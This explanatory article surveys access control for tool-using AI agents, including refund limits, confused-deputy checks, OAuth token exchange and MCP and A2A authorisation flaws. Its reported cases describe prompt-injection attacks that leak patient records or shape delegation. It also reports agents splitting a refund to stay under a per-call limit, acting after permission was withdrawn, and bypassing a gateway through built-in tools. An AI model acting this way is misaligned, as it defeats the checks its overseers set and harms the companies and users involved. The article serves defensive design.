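IntentFlow can also be too strict. In a test with hard-to-identify server addresses, it completed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, though that generously assumes the user always answers correctly.

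For the results in the table, the researchers supplied correct contracts and told the system which documents contained injections. The results therefore measure how well IntentFlow applies a contract, not how well a model drafts one. When the researchers repeated the 400 main tasks with contracts that GPT-4o-mini drafted, no decision changed, but they warn that these tasks do little to test the drafting. They did not test the drafting model together with the component that guesses which arguments need protection in unfamiliar tools. That component missed 25.9% of the arguments that needed protection.

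The circularity argument only partly applies to IntentFlow. The drafting model reads the user's request and not the retrieved documents, so a stranger's text can't influence the contract unless the user pastes it in. But the model can still misread an innocent request, and a model tampered with during training could write a bad contract without any injection. A policy that comes only from the company's records avoids both problems.

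In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested a model-drafted policy in coding agents. In their system, CapScope, a model uses the developer's request and the names of the project's files to predict which permissions the task needs. Ordinary code checks the draft and freezes it before any agent reads a file. Each agent then gets a smaller set of permissions, so the one that runs tests can't edit source code.

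| Policy | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 |
| Fixed list of dangerous operations | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| Written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the draft left out permission to edit the source. The three successful attacks are more relevant to the dispute. Bouras and colleagues explain that an agent can have broader permissions than its job requires, and that injected text can affect how the lead agent describes a job to another agent, and therefore which permissions that agent receives. Freezing the draft prevented an injection from expanding the total set of permissions, but not from influencing how the agents divided them. The test used one model and five small repairs, so the sizes of these differences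 are rough estimates.

A company can combine the two approaches. In *Trident* (2026), a model drafts rules for each task under a fixed root policy, and an ordinary call has to satisfy both. If a call passes the root policy but fails a task rule, the user reviews it. A drafting mistake can make the task rules too strict or too loose, but it can't permit anything the root policy forbids.

The fixed list and IntentFlow each refuse some calls that the other would allow. IntentFlow would refuse the call with the unknown account, ACCT-7730, as it stands, because the number appears only in the customer's message. If Ana copied the number into her request, IntentFlow would treat it as her choice and accept the call, but the fixed list would still refuse it. If Ana asked only for a summary and the model tried to refund €150 to the account on file, the fixed list would allow the refund. IntentFlow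 would refuse it, because a contract drafted from her request would contain no account to pay.

### Holding a call for approval

Some customers really do change banks, so the company may not want to refuse every new account. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that can allow a call, deny it, or hold it until someone outside the agent decides.

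Their design is an example of out-of-band enforcement. Separate software between the agent and its tools examines every request and response, and the agent can't change its rules or bypass it. The data's owner sets a limit on what any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can narrow that limit but not widen it. When the software holds a call, it stores it and sends nothing to the tool. The call expires unless an authorised person approves it in time.

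Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested a simplified version with four models and imitations of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. A run failed if protected data reached the model or the final answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. Among agents with the same written safety rules, the software cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from hiding data, while forbidden changes alone fell from 5.5% to zero.

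The agent also completed the requested job in fewer runs, down from 79.1% to 60.9%. This is partly because the software was meant to deny or hold the requests in 12 of the 71 tasks, and the scoring counted those as unfinished work. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, so the test is weak evidence of how often such a system would obstruct ordinary work. The version tested couldn't resume a call after approval, so the test confirmed only that held calls stay held.

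An agent can resume safely only if the approval names the exact call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares two agents that read email and send replies approved by a user, Alice. In one, her approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can take effect after she approves her reply but before the agent sends it. The agent then sends her private data to the attacker, which uses up the approval, so her own reply is never sent.

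In the other agent, Alice approves the exact content and recipient, so an injected call can run only if it is identical to what she approved. The paper proves that this leaks nothing more to an attacker who sees the messages and their order. An attacker who also sees their timing could learn whether the private data matches the reply, but that would rarely matter.

A manager should therefore approve the refund as "€150 for order 1182 to ACCT-7730", not as "one refund". The vaguer approval would allow the agent to issue a €900 refund.

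*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws of this kind, now fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen hadn't shown. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, the product ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved running it.

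Agent frameworks also differ in how they connect an approval to a call. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval step matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. IntentFlow uses a similar fingerprint, a hash of the tool's name and values. It computes the hash again just before running the call and blocks the call if the two hashes differ.

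A matching fingerprint shows that the call hasn't changed, but not that the approval is still valid. The manager might withdraw it after learning that someone has taken over the customer's email. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three customer-service tasks by withdrawing permission just before the agent's first change. Gemma 4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all went ahead in every run, and the benchmark's automatic scoring gave them full marks. None of the changes took effect when the service checked the permission in the same indivisible step as the change.

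The models had no information showing that the permission was gone. In another of his tests, a timely notice reduced the number of runs with unauthorised changes from 25 of 36 to one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 30 to none for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A notice lets the agent stop or look for another permitted way to finish. The service still needs its own check, since permission can be withdrawn after the model has written its last call.

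### Many small refunds

Per-call authorisation can miss abuse spread across several calls, even when every rule is correct. Suppose the customer who paid €900 for order 1182 hides a request for five refunds of €180 each. Every call names the right order, pays the account on file and stays below the €200 ceiling, so ScopeGate allows all five and the customer gets the full €900.

The idempotency key helps only if the payment service recognises the later calls as repeats. If the software creates a new key for each call, the service treats the five calls as separate refunds. If the software creates one key for Ana's whole request, the service stops the extra refunds but also blocks a legitimate second one.

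An agent can split a payment into smaller ones even when no attacker is involved. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested their company's product, using a simulated version of its checks. The agent received a request for a $1,200 refund, which it was supposed to pass to a person, and each call was limited to $500. No call above the limit ran, but in nine trials the agent made smaller refunds within it.

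Closing the gap requires a rule that takes earlier calls into account. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up an agent's transfers over five minutes and refuses any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000. If each transfer is 1,000, the first two go through and the third is refused. Other rules in the same guide limit the number of calls or allow each approval to be used only once.

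These totals cover only one session, and the program that calls the tool supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can therefore reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. This also resets the running total. If the refund agent starts a new session for each customer message, and five messages ask for €180 each, the total would start from zero each time.

The refund service is a better place to keep the total, because every refund passes through it, whichever session it began in. It could record how much the company has refunded on each order and require approval above €200. It would have to check and update that figure in one step, or two refunds arriving together could both pass based on the old total. Millstone and colleagues include the same condition in their model for rules about past calls, but their released version doesn't run such rules.

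A total for each order wouldn't reveal an employee who makes small, improper refunds on many different orders. To catch this, the service would need a total for each employee, but every request arrives under the agent's service account.

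## Checking what the user is allowed to do

The shared service account also prevents the refund service from applying Ana's €200 limit.

### What a shared service account hides

The agent's software can tell Ana and her manager apart because each has logged in, but the refund service treats them as the same caller, with the same €5,000 limit.

MCP servers often hide the caller in the same way. An MCP server is a separate program that runs the tools and holds the logins they need. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the databases and services behind the server decide whether to allow each request based on the server's identity, and can't tell which agent sent the request or why.

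A request can therefore carry a valid credential even though the user never allowed the action. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. The inbox contains text from a stranger requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The payment service makes the payment because the credential is valid.

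The same gap affects logs. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a company with dozens of MCP servers, each built by a team that handled logins its own way. To find out who had used a tool and on whose behalf, staff had to match incompatible logs from about a dozen systems. When an employee left, someone had to contact every server team to remove that person's access.

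### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy problem for agents exactly. They represent permissions as a set of pairs, R. If the pair (Ana, Ana's calendar) is in R, Ana may access her calendar. The agent has its own pairs. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and both of these are true:

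- (user, target) ∉ R: the user has no right to the target.
- (agent, target) ∈ R: the agent has one.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to read the HR database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets the salaries.

This employee has logged in and made the request themselves, so there is no injection to detect. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for authorisation in agents, uses pairs of tests that share the same prompt, tool and target. Only the caller and the session's permissions differ. The agent should act for one caller and refuse the other, so a filter that reads only the request must get one of them wrong.

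Siu and colleagues classify the problem as a failure of "source authorization", but their formula for that property requires only that the source of an instruction be authenticated. The employee is authenticated, so the formula alone would not catch this case, and a developer also has to check the pairs.

Each pair of user and target gives only a yes-or-no answer, so the target has to be specific enough to reflect any limit on what the user may do. For example, Ana may use the refund service, but only for refunds up to €200. To enforce that limit, the check has to pair her with a refund of a particular size rather than the refund service as a whole.

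### Ana asks for €900

Suppose Ana decides that the customer with the cracked jug deserves all their money back. She asks the agent to refund €900 for order 1182 to the account on file. Nobody has hidden any text in the customer's message, and the model writes exactly what she asked for:

```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "1182", "amount": 900, "account": "ACCT-2051"}}
```

Almost every check covered so far would let this call through:

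| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the call | Every value has the right type | Pass |
| Source of the instruction | Ana, who may instruct the agent | Pass |
| Match with the request | Ana named the order, the amount and the account | Pass |
| Permitted values | The order and the account are both on the list | Pass |
| Agent's limit | €900 is below €5,000 | Pass |
| Ana's limit | €900 is above €200 | Refuse |

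R contains (agent, €900 refund) but not (Ana, €900 refund). Without the last check, the refund service pays, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

The policy in the earlier ScopeGate example had a ceiling of €200, which would also have stopped this call. That ceiling suited Ana but would be too low for her manager, so the software has to work out the ceiling for each user:

allowed amount = min(user's limit, agent's limit)

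For Ana, the refund limit is min(€200, €5,000) = €200. For a director who may refund €10,000, it is €5,000, because the company doesn't allow the agent to refund more. To apply this rule, the software needs the user's identity and refund limit, and it can't take either from the model.

### Taking the identity from the login session

In 2026, the security company Quarkslab demonstrated that a tool that takes the user's identity from the model can expose other users' data. The company built a deliberately flawed medical assistant that lets patients log in and ask about their own records. The model can call a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's history. When a tester logged in as patient 1 and asked for another patient's history by number, the assistant provided it.

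Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the assistant could access only the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed. But the assistant again disclosed another patient's data when the tester gave it a web page with a hidden instruction.

The stricter prompt changed what the model was likely to request, but the tool still returned any record whose number it received. The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and a current model might not be fooled by that page. But the tool would still disclose the wrong record if the model were fooled in some other way or wrote the wrong number.

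The repair was a few lines of ordinary code in the tool, and Quarkslab gives two versions. One compares the number from the model with the patient number in the login session and refuses if they differ. The other removes the number from the tool's inputs:

```
def get_my_medical_history():
    return fetch_record(session["user_id"])
```

The model can still decide when to call this function but cannot specify another patient. With the repaired tool, the attack through the web page failed even under the original, weaker prompt.

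Removing the input works when users may see only their own data. A doctor has many patients, so the model has to supply a patient number, and the tool should check it against the list of patients that doctor treats. The model also has to supply the amount for the refund tool, because it varies from case to case. The software takes Ana's name from her session, looks up her refund limit and compares it with the amount in the call.

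The limit should come from the company's records each time, not from the agent's memory. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious document and saves a false note that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. When Alice later asks for data she isn't allowed to see, the agent finds the note and gives her access, though she may not know the note exists.

### MCP servers that don't know who is calling

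Huang and colleagues looked for a related problem, "caller identity confusion", in 6,137 public MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. A server has this problem if it accepts a login during one caller's session and then lets other callers benefit from it. A caller here is an agent or other program that sends requests to the server.

MCPAuthChecker works in three stages. It first finds where a tool call starts to run in a server's code. It then follows every path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a permission check that applies to the current call. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, MCPAuthChecker runs the tool and observes whether the server refuses.

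It found insecure behaviour in 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. The share may be higher, because the paper's breakdown by popularity covers only about 5,400 servers, and 2,846 is about 53% of those. The breakdown also gives the causes:

| Cause | Servers |
|---|---|
| The server never checks permission | 1,279 |
| The server checks once, saves the result and reuses it | 242 |
| The server checks while running, but relies on shared memory or covers only some calls | 1,639 |

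These counts add up to more than 2,846, apparently because some servers have more than one problem. Many popular servers were also insecure. Of the 66 in the breakdown with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, only 23 were secure.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to convenience and to MCP servers having no reliable way to know who is asking. Unlike an ordinary web application, an MCP server receives requests written by a model, which may not pass on the user's identity. Developers therefore check the user's login once and keep the result. Some of the servers log in to Slack or Amazon's cloud with a powerful credential when they start, then use it for anyone who can call their tools.

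In a manual check of 100 projects, MCPAuthChecker detected 90–92% of what it should have when looking for permission checks, with false alarms in 4–5% of cases. But a flagged server isn't necessarily open to attack, because the attacker has to be able to send it requests, and many MCP servers run on one person's computer for that person's own agent. In a separate review of 87 projects with more than 1,000 stars each, the team found eight with login flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

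The study also understates the problem, because a server passes if it can distinguish one program from another. The refund agent is a single program that many people use, so an MCP server could identify the agent correctly on every call without identifying Ana as the person using it.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues recommend a separate session for each connection, tied to the caller that opened it. In their sample code, the server compares the name the caller gives with a stored one, which proves little unless something else confirms the caller's name.

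### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work, had a flaw of this sort in its AI products. Its chat assistant, Virtual Agent, can file tickets and reset passwords, and companies often connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams. When a message arrives from outside, ServiceNow has to match it to an employee's account.

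The security company AppOmni found two weaknesses in how ServiceNow checked where messages came from and who sent them, as Knowles (2026) reports in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*. The secret meant to show that a message came from an approved channel was the same for every customer. ServiceNow also linked the sender to an employee's account by email address, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity. Together, these weaknesses let an outsider with no login pose as any employee, including an administrator, and have AI agents carry out tasks in that person's name.

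GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-12420, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Unlike the refund service, which uses a shared account and receives no user's name, ServiceNow's agents received a name that could be false. Checking permissions wouldn't have stopped an attacker who gave an administrator's name, because the software would have found that the administrator's rights covered the request.

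ServiceNow fixed the flaw in most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025 and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before then, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run the software themselves need Now Assist AI Agents 5.1.18 or 5.2.19, and Virtual Agent API 3.15.2 or 4.0.4, or later releases. Knowles adds that the immediate changes included replacing the shared credentials and removing a powerful example agent. AppOmni also advised companies to require stronger proof before linking an outside sender to an account.

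### Signing each message

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) proposes stronger proof for every message a user sends. Each user has a secret key, which the user's software combines with the message, the user's name, the session, the time and a single-use random number to compute a short code. A gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, checks the code. It runs on a separate machine that the agent has no login for.

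Every tool call then has to refer to the latest verified message in the session, and the gateway applies the permissions of that message's sender. An attacker who writes a message claiming to come from the system's owner can't compute the owner's code without the key.

Kodathala tested how much checking identity helps, using nine incidents reconstructed from a published study of agents. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the values in each call blocked four. In the other five, the attacker pretended to be someone else and used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. Rules that ignore identity must allow that tool for both the owner and the attacker or for neither, just as a single refund ceiling must apply to both Ana and her manager. Kodathala wrote both versions and the tests, so the comparison is more useful for explaining why identity matters than for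 predicting how well a product would perform.

In a larger test, 14 models each refused between 38% and 100% of eight attacks, and a fifteenth, tested on only four, refused one. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of the 15. Kodathala points out that this result follows from the policy, which denied the dangerous tools to anyone but the owner.

The code proves that Ana sent the latest message, but not that she wanted everything the agent does next, so a refund triggered by injected text would still go through if it was within her limit. The gateway also blocked seven calls that would have served an attacker in AgentDojo's simulated bank, but Kodathala credits a list of known payees, since the calls triggered by the injected text ran under the user's own identity. The list also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee.

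A gateway can't protect an action if the agent can go around it. In trials with two agent programs, the model carried out the sensitive action through the program's built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. Developers can turn those tools off. They can also keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to use.

### Whose rights the agent should use

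Once the software knows who is asking, the company can have the agent act under that person's rights or under a service account. Kumar and colleagues run a gateway that supports both, and separate three cases. Their paper describes a system in daily use but reports no security tests. For the refund agent, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Limit the refund service applies | Whom the log can name | Suitable for |
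|---|---|---|---|
| Act as the user | Ana's €200 | Ana | Services that have an account for each user |
| Check the user, then use a service account | The service account's €5,000 | Ana and the service account | Services that accept only a shared login |
| Use a service account alone | The service account's limit | The service account | Scheduled jobs with no user present |

Acting as the user is the best default when a person is present. If an employee asks an assistant to summarise unread mail, the request should reach the mail service under that employee's identity, so that the service opens only that mailbox. The gateway decides whether a person may use a tool, and the service decides which data they may see. The company therefore doesn't have to copy every service's rules into the gateway, and it can remove a departing employee's access in one place.

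This choice protects data from users who lack the rights to see it, but an attacker can still reach that data through the agent of a user who has those rights. CyberScoop reports another finding by AppOmni, in which an employee with few rights hid instructions in a ServiceNow record. When a more powerful colleague's agent read the record, it could recruit other agents and open restricted data. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. A manager's refund agent has the same weakness, so it still needs its own limits.

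Some services can't distinguish between users because they accept only one key. In that case, the gateway identifies the user and checks that this person may use the service account before attaching the key. Kumar and colleagues consider this the case most designs get wrong, because without the check anyone who can reach the tool gains all the account's rights. The gateway records both the person and the account.

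That check isn't enough for Ana's €900 refund, however, because it only covers whether she may use the service account. She may, since her job is to make refunds, so the refund service would compare €900 with the account's €5,000 limit and pay. The company could create two service accounts, one with a limit of €200 for support staff and one with a limit of €5,000 for managers, and have the gateway choose between them. Or the gateway could compare the amount with Ana's own limit before it attaches the key. Two accounts are simpler if the company has only a few levels of authority, but comparing amounts works better if limits differ from person to person. aiAuthZ would need an added rule for the second option, because its published rules cover file paths, web addresses, recipients and file sizes but not sums of money.

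A job that no person starts, such as one that lists the day's refunds each night, can use a service account alone. Kumar and colleagues bar such jobs from obtaining any user's credentials, so a faulty job can't read an employee's mail by posing as that employee. The account should also have only the rights the job needs, so the refund job's account should be able to read records but not make payments.

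An unattended job can still act for a particular person. Suppose the company adds a nightly job that pays every refund in a queue, and Ana can add entries to the queue. If the job checks only its service account's limit, it will pay a €900 refund that Ana enters, even if that exceeds her own limit. The queue has to record who made each entry, and the job has to check that person's limit before it pays.

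## Passing the user's authority from service to service

To apply Ana's limit, the refund service needs evidence that a request is hers. For this, most web services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone with an access token that has limited powers. A name in an ordinary field isn't sufficient evidence, because any program can write one. Ana's password would be sufficient, but every program that handled it could then do anything she can.

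### The roles in OAuth

OAuth has four roles. In the refund example, Ana types her request on a support website, which passes it to the agent:

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User ("resource owner") | Logs in and lends authority | Ana |
| Client | Obtains a token and sends it with each request | The support website |
| Authorisation server | Checks the login and issues tokens | The company's login service |
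| Resource server | Checks the token and does the work | The agent's software |

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the usual process. The client sends the user's browser to the authorisation server, where the user logs in and approves the access. The browser brings back a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret it generated at the start, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.

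A token's scope lists the kinds of action it permits, such as "refund" or "read-orders". Its audience is the service that may accept it. The agent is the audience of Ana's first token, because the website sends her request to the agent.

### Why one token shouldn't go to every service

The agent now has to call two more services, one that looks up orders and one that makes refunds. Forwarding Ana's token to both is the quickest solution, but both services then have to accept a token meant for the agent, so the token's audience no longer restricts which services accept it. The token also needs both scopes, which gives the order service a refund permission it never uses.

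An access token is usually a bearer token, which a service accepts from whoever holds it. If attackers break into the order service, or find the token in one of its logs, they can use it to act as Ana at the refund service. Dissanayaka calls this failure audience confusion and considers it the default outcome when nobody ties tokens to a single service.

To prevent a token issued for one service from being used at another, the authorisation server has to write one audience into each token, and every service has to reject tokens meant for a different audience. A thief who steals a token from the refund service could still use it there. The company can prevent this by binding the token to a cryptographic key that only the agent's software holds, so a copy is useless without the key.

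### Token exchange, step by step

With separate tokens for each service, the agent needs a way to turn Ana's token into one for the refund service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines one in RFC 8693, written by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The agent's software sends the authorisation server a request with these contents, shown here in simplified form:

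```
grant_type:     token-exchange
subject_token:  Ana's token for the agent
actor_token:    the agent's own token
audience:       refund-service
scope:          refund
```

The exchange then takes four steps:

1. The authorisation server checks that the request really comes from the agent's software. If it skipped this step, anyone who stole Ana's token could exchange it for others.
2. It checks that both tokens are valid.
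3. It decides whether this agent may act for Ana at the refund service. Ana's token can help by naming the agent in a field called "may_act".
4. It issues a new token, and the agent's software attaches this token to the refund call.

The agent should request a separate token for each service. Jones and colleagues explain that a single request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service. For example, two scopes at two services make four permissions, including a useless one to make refunds at the order service.

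If the agent leaves out its own token, the new token names only Ana. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the refund service can't distinguish the agent from Ana. When the new token names both, they call it delegation. The difference affects refund limits as well as the log. If a director may refund up to €10,000 but the agent only €5,000, an impersonation token gives the refund service no basis for applying the lower limit.

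### What the refund service can check

The contents of Ana's new token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "sub":   "ana",
  "act":   {"sub": "refund-agent"},
  "aud":   "refund-service",
  "scope": "refund",
  "exp":   1796472000
}
```

The last field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case noon UTC on 5 December 2026. The authorisation server signs the token, so nobody can change a field unnoticed. Suppose Ana asks for the €900 refund again:

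| Field | The refund service's check | Result for €900 |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | Did the company's login service sign this? | Pass |
| aud (audience) | Is the token for the refund service? | Pass |
| exp (expiry) | Is it still before noon? | Pass |
| scope | Does the token permit refunds? | Pass |
| act (actor) | Is €900 within the agent's €5,000? | Pass |
| sub (subject) | Is €900 within Ana's €200? | Refuse |

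A service that checked only the token's scope would pay the refund, because Ana's token and her manager's both have the scope "refund", which permits refunds but doesn't specify an amount.

The company could instead define two scopes, one for refunds up to €200 and one for larger refunds, and never issue the second for Ana. That works for a few fixed levels. The company could also write her limit into the token, but the limit would be out of date if her manager changed it before the token expired. Looking up her limit in the company's records for each request avoids this. Since each request now identifies the employee behind it, the refund service can also add up Ana's refunds across orders, which it couldn't do when every request arrived under one service account.

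### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol has rules for tokens between an agent and an MCP server. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026, but earlier revisions had already established the main parts of these rules (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). The table shows when each rule appeared.

| Rule in the current revision | Since |
|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional | June 2025 or earlier |
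| The client requests a token for one named server, and the server rejects tokens meant for others | Mid-2025 |
| A server must not pass the client's token on to another service | June 2025 or earlier |
| The client must protect the one-time code with a secret | June 2025 or earlier, with stricter rules since November 2025 |
| The client must check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names one | July 2026 |

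*The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates the rule on audiences to mid-2025. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025) already criticised the effects of the ban on token passthrough, the practice of passing tokens along.

The newest rule in the table protects clients that deal with several authorisation servers, one of which may be hostile and could trick the client into sending it a code from an honest server. The Model Context Protocol's official announcement (2026) also lists a rule against using login details from one authorisation server with another. The protection is still incomplete, because the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page allows a client to proceed when a response doesn't name the authorisation server, provided the server doesn't advertise that it includes its name.

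Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server with no login can still comply with the protocol. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that H. Zhou, X. Zhang and colleagues scanned 7,973 live remote MCP servers and found that over 40% offered their tools without authentication. Some of those may offer only public information. But the team also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw. MCP advises servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate through standard input and output to take their credentials from the local environment.

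The ban on passthrough also doesn't ensure that Ana's identity reaches the refund service. Suppose the company puts its refund tool on an MCP server, which calls the refund service. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the MCP server must use a separate token for that call, but the token doesn't have to name Ana. If the server obtains a token for its own service account, with a limit of €5,000, it obeys the ban and still loses her identity. Token exchange (RFC 8693) would keep it, but isn't among the standards on which MCP bases its authorisation rules.

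The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, which makes it harder to apply a 2026 fix from Huang and colleagues, who advised MCP servers to tie a separate session to each caller. A server that needs to remember something between calls should now create a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Like any value from a model, a handle could come from a stranger's text, so the server should record which user each handle belongs to and check that the token names the same user. Once a server uses authorisation, every request must include a token.

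### Authority along a chain of agents

Suppose the refund agent hands the payment to a second agent. The second agent can exchange its token for one that records the whole delegation chain:

```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {"sub": "payment-agent",
        "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"}}
```

Ana remains the subject however many agents join the chain. The outer actor is the agent making the call, and the inner actor is the previous agent in the chain.

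Each agent should also receive no more authority than the one before it. If A₁ is the set of actions the first agent may take and A₂ the set for the second, then A₂ ⊆ A₁, meaning that everything in A₂ is also in A₁. For Ana's request about the broken milk jug, the sets could shrink like this:

| Holder | Permitted refunds |
|---|---|
| Ana | Up to €200 on any order |
| Refund agent, for this task | Up to €200 on order 1182 |
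| Payment agent | €40 on order 1182 |

Token exchange allows this narrowing but doesn't enforce it, because each authorisation server follows its own policy. Other kinds of token enforce it by design. Any holder of a macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, can add a restriction to it, but nobody can remove one.

The record of earlier agents is also of limited use, because under RFC 8693 it is only informational. The refund service may consider only the subject, the token's other main fields and the current actor when it makes its decision. So if the company distrusts the refund agent, the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange, because the refund service isn't supposed to reject the payment agent's token for that reason.

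*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a survey of standards, concludes that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain.

### Proposals at the IETF

Several proposals would fill this gap, but those below are individual drafts, which their authors can submit without the IETF's endorsement.

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common way to describe agents acting for people. In this format, McGuinness separates the registered client, the person who gave permission and the agent using it, so that a service doesn't have to infer one from another. The April version expired on 1 November 2026, although authors often replace an expired draft with a new one.
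- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose and whether a service can verify it. Their June version expires on 17 December 2026.
- AIMS, a broader design for agent identity, still had unfinished security sections when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

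A company that builds on one of these drafts may have to change its software when the details change.

Cross-application grants are closer to everyday use. They let a company's login service vouch for an employee to another application's authorisation server, which then issues its own token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has an extension of this kind, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which it declared stable in 2026. An administrator decides centrally which MCP servers employees may use, so employees don't have to approve each one. The extension's stable status doesn't mean that the underlying IETF work is a finished standard. Central approval determines which servers Ana may use, but it doesn't establish which refunds she wants.

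### How A2A loses the user

Agents from different companies often communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in version 1.0.0 of its specification. They used language models to turn the text into 929 precise statements and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. A search of this map found 16 possible attacks. The team reviewed these by hand, confirmed 11, rejected four and found one duplicate.

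One confirmed weakness of A2A is that the user's identity can be lost when agents pass on a task. Each agent authenticates only the agent that contacted it directly. If Ana's agent passes a task to agent B, and B passes it to agent C, C can authenticate B but has no standard way to identify Ana as the user.

This becomes dangerous when C needs a login for another service. Its request travels back through B to Ana's agent, which shows it to Ana. To her, the request seems to come from her own agent, and the protocol gives her no information about which agent will use the login or why. If B is hostile, it can keep the credentials that pass through it and use them later.

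Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the user and the chain, for instance through token exchange, along with tokens that work for only one service and one holder. They tested the idea on a mathematical model of the protocol, where the existing rules allowed a violation and adding the record removed it. The team reported the problem to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee is working with them on a fix.

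A2A also has a weakness similar to the risk with handles in MCP. It gives each continuing conversation an identifier but doesn't define who owns the conversation, so another authenticated client that learns the identifier can join and receive answers based on the first client's information.

These findings concern what the specification permits, and Lotfi and colleagues didn't test any company's product. A company can add its own record of the user, but the record helps only if every agent in the chain can interpret it, which is hard to arrange between companies that have never worked together. That is the main argument for putting the record into the protocol.

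### Eight requirements for delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi start from the assumption that an attacker fully controls the agent's model. They ask what the rest of the system needs so that the agent still can't exceed the authority someone gave it. They arrive at eight requirements, and judge how far existing standards meet them:

| Requirement | Token exchange | MCP authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Every step traces back to a person's permission | Yes | Partly |
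| Each handover can only narrow authority | Partly | No |
| A token works only for the program that received it | No | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | No or partly |
| Revocation quickly reaches every checkpoint | No | No or partly |
| A tamper-evident log links each action to its chain | Partly | No or partly |
| Code outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

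"No or partly" marks three places where Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP differently in two of their tables. They base the ratings on their own reading of the specifications and invite others to challenge them.

They also examined three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none met any of the requirements by default. They ran a scripted agent on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which found no check on the values in a call.

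The proposed remedy is a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. At each handover, it issues a short-lived token that permits less than the previous one and works only for the receiving agent, and it checks that token at every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised second agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad token. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. It took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so speed is no reason to leave out such a check.

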